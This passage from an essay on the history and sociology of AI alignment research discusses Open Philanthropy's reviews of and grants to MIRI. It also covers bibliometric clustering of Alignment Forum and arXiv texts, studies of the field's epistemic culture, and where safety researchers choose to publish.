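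Funders also had views on research methods. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research. It had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Its staff first asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. All five came from the agent foundations agenda, and four were about logical uncertainty. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics shared the reviewing. Two advisers and one or two academics read each of the four results that had been written up as papers. Only Christiano and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, reviewed the fifth, logical induction, because it was not yet written up. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the whole agenda.

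The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about a computer system that reasons about its own proofs. The paper's outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if, within 20 years, somebody used deep learning to build transformative AI, meaning AI with very large effects on the world.

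Before the review, MIRI predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. This was a fair warning about a hurried review, but it also meant that a bad review could be only weak evidence against MIRI. Open Philanthropy knew of few people clearly qualified to judge the work. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these subjects the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about the work.

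The four advisers, Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei, also co-wrote *Concrete Problems* with two others. Open Philanthropy's judgement and the paper's programme of experiments are therefore not independent evidence of what the field thought. The same few people had concluded that safety research should stay close to existing machine learning, and they expressed this view in both the paper and their advice to Open Philanthropy.

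Money doesn't explain why MIRI originally chose theory. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 without any grant from Open Philanthropy, and it announced its machine-learning agenda in May 2016, before receiving one. MIRI (2016) called the grant its largest to date and planned to spend it on both agendas. A grant equal to about a quarter of its annual budget could have pushed it towards machine learning. Open Philanthropy listed the new agenda among its reasons for hope, but it wasn't confident that MIRI would add value in that area.

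Open Philanthropy's next decision favoured theory. In October 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, enough for about half of MIRI's budget. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, one of the main reasons was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy considered outstanding. The balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical. The outside review was better evidence of the quality of MIRI's work than approval from a forum that rewarded only what its members liked, though one reviewer is not many for a decision of that size.

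Corrigibility, which the 2016 review did not cover, was easier for other researchers to take up. By 2017, people at CHAI were publishing papers on it and on how to specify human values. MIRI had proposed both subjects, so researchers elsewhere were willing to adopt its problems when they could see how to work on them. This makes it less likely that they ignored logical uncertainty only because it came from an unfamiliar forum.

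### Counting papers and posts

To look for patterns in the whole literature, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected 2,138 posts from the AI Alignment Forum, whose archive includes the IAFF's posts, and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, the main preprint server for machine learning. A language model turned the title and abstract of each into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects had similar lists. For forum posts without an abstract, the researchers used the opening paragraphs. A clustering program then sorted the texts into five groups without information about their authors or sources.

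Kirchner and colleagues named the groups afterwards, based on their most frequent authors and words. Three were mainly theoretical: alignment foundations, value alignment and AI governance. The other two were more applied. One concerned systems that act in an environment, and the other concerned systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models. The theoretical work tended to be on the forum and the applied work on arXiv. Alignment foundations was the oldest and largest group, with 988 texts.

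This supports the idea that venue and method go together, but the same pattern would appear if people chose venues that suited how they already worked. The authorship counts suggest that they did, and much of what looks like the forum's style was the style of a few prolific writers. The five most productive writers on foundations, including Armstrong, Garrabrant and Demski, have 444 author credits, equal to up to 45 per cent of the texts in that group. Their true share is lower, because a text written by two of them counts twice. In the group that covers language models, the top five have 75 credits across 593 texts, or at most 13 per cent.

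The boundary between the two venues was also gradual. Kirchner and colleagues trained a second program to distinguish alignment papers on arXiv from other AI papers that the alignment papers cited. Although it had trained only on arXiv papers, it classified Alignment Forum posts as alignment research and quantum physics papers as something else. So the forum and arXiv had a recognisable subject in common.

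Kirchner and colleagues warned that the choice of five groups was partly subjective, and that texts in the same group did not necessarily use the same method. Their first collection also missed many recent arXiv papers. When they used the second program to find more, they found that the number on arXiv was growing as fast as the number on the forum. Comparing the methods the same people used when writing for each venue would better test the venue's influence, but Kirchner and colleagues did not do this.

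In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) asked how the same community develops and maintains itself. They examined four of its activities (web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions) and did not count texts. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They open with an imaginary student who joins a reading group on books like *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and reads papers from the forums in the evenings.

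If that is how people enter the field, the forums influence research mainly by affecting which problems seem important to newcomers. The student in the example goes on to build real systems, so the forums affected the student's choice of career without making the work theoretical. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities in depth, such as AI ethics researchers who focus on present harms. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of this influence comes from online forums and how much from the friends, jobs and funding that any new field has.

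Experimental work had become central by the time of *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which scored the philosophical positions of 94 influential alignment papers by hand. The study started from four papers with more than 1,000 citations each: the 2017 preferences paper and three about training language models to be helpful or follow instructions. This choice is some evidence of which work became canonical, although counting citations favours papers over forum posts.

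Machine-learning researchers now publish some findings first on LessWrong, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. The site once had hardly any experiments, but it can therefore carry them when people have systems to study. Part of the attraction is speed, since even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in this field, according to Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research.

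Fewer outsiders check work that isn't published in academic venues. According to Transformer, language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability don't engage with these venues and so reinvent existing methods. The AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish there. Some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and others said that they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper.
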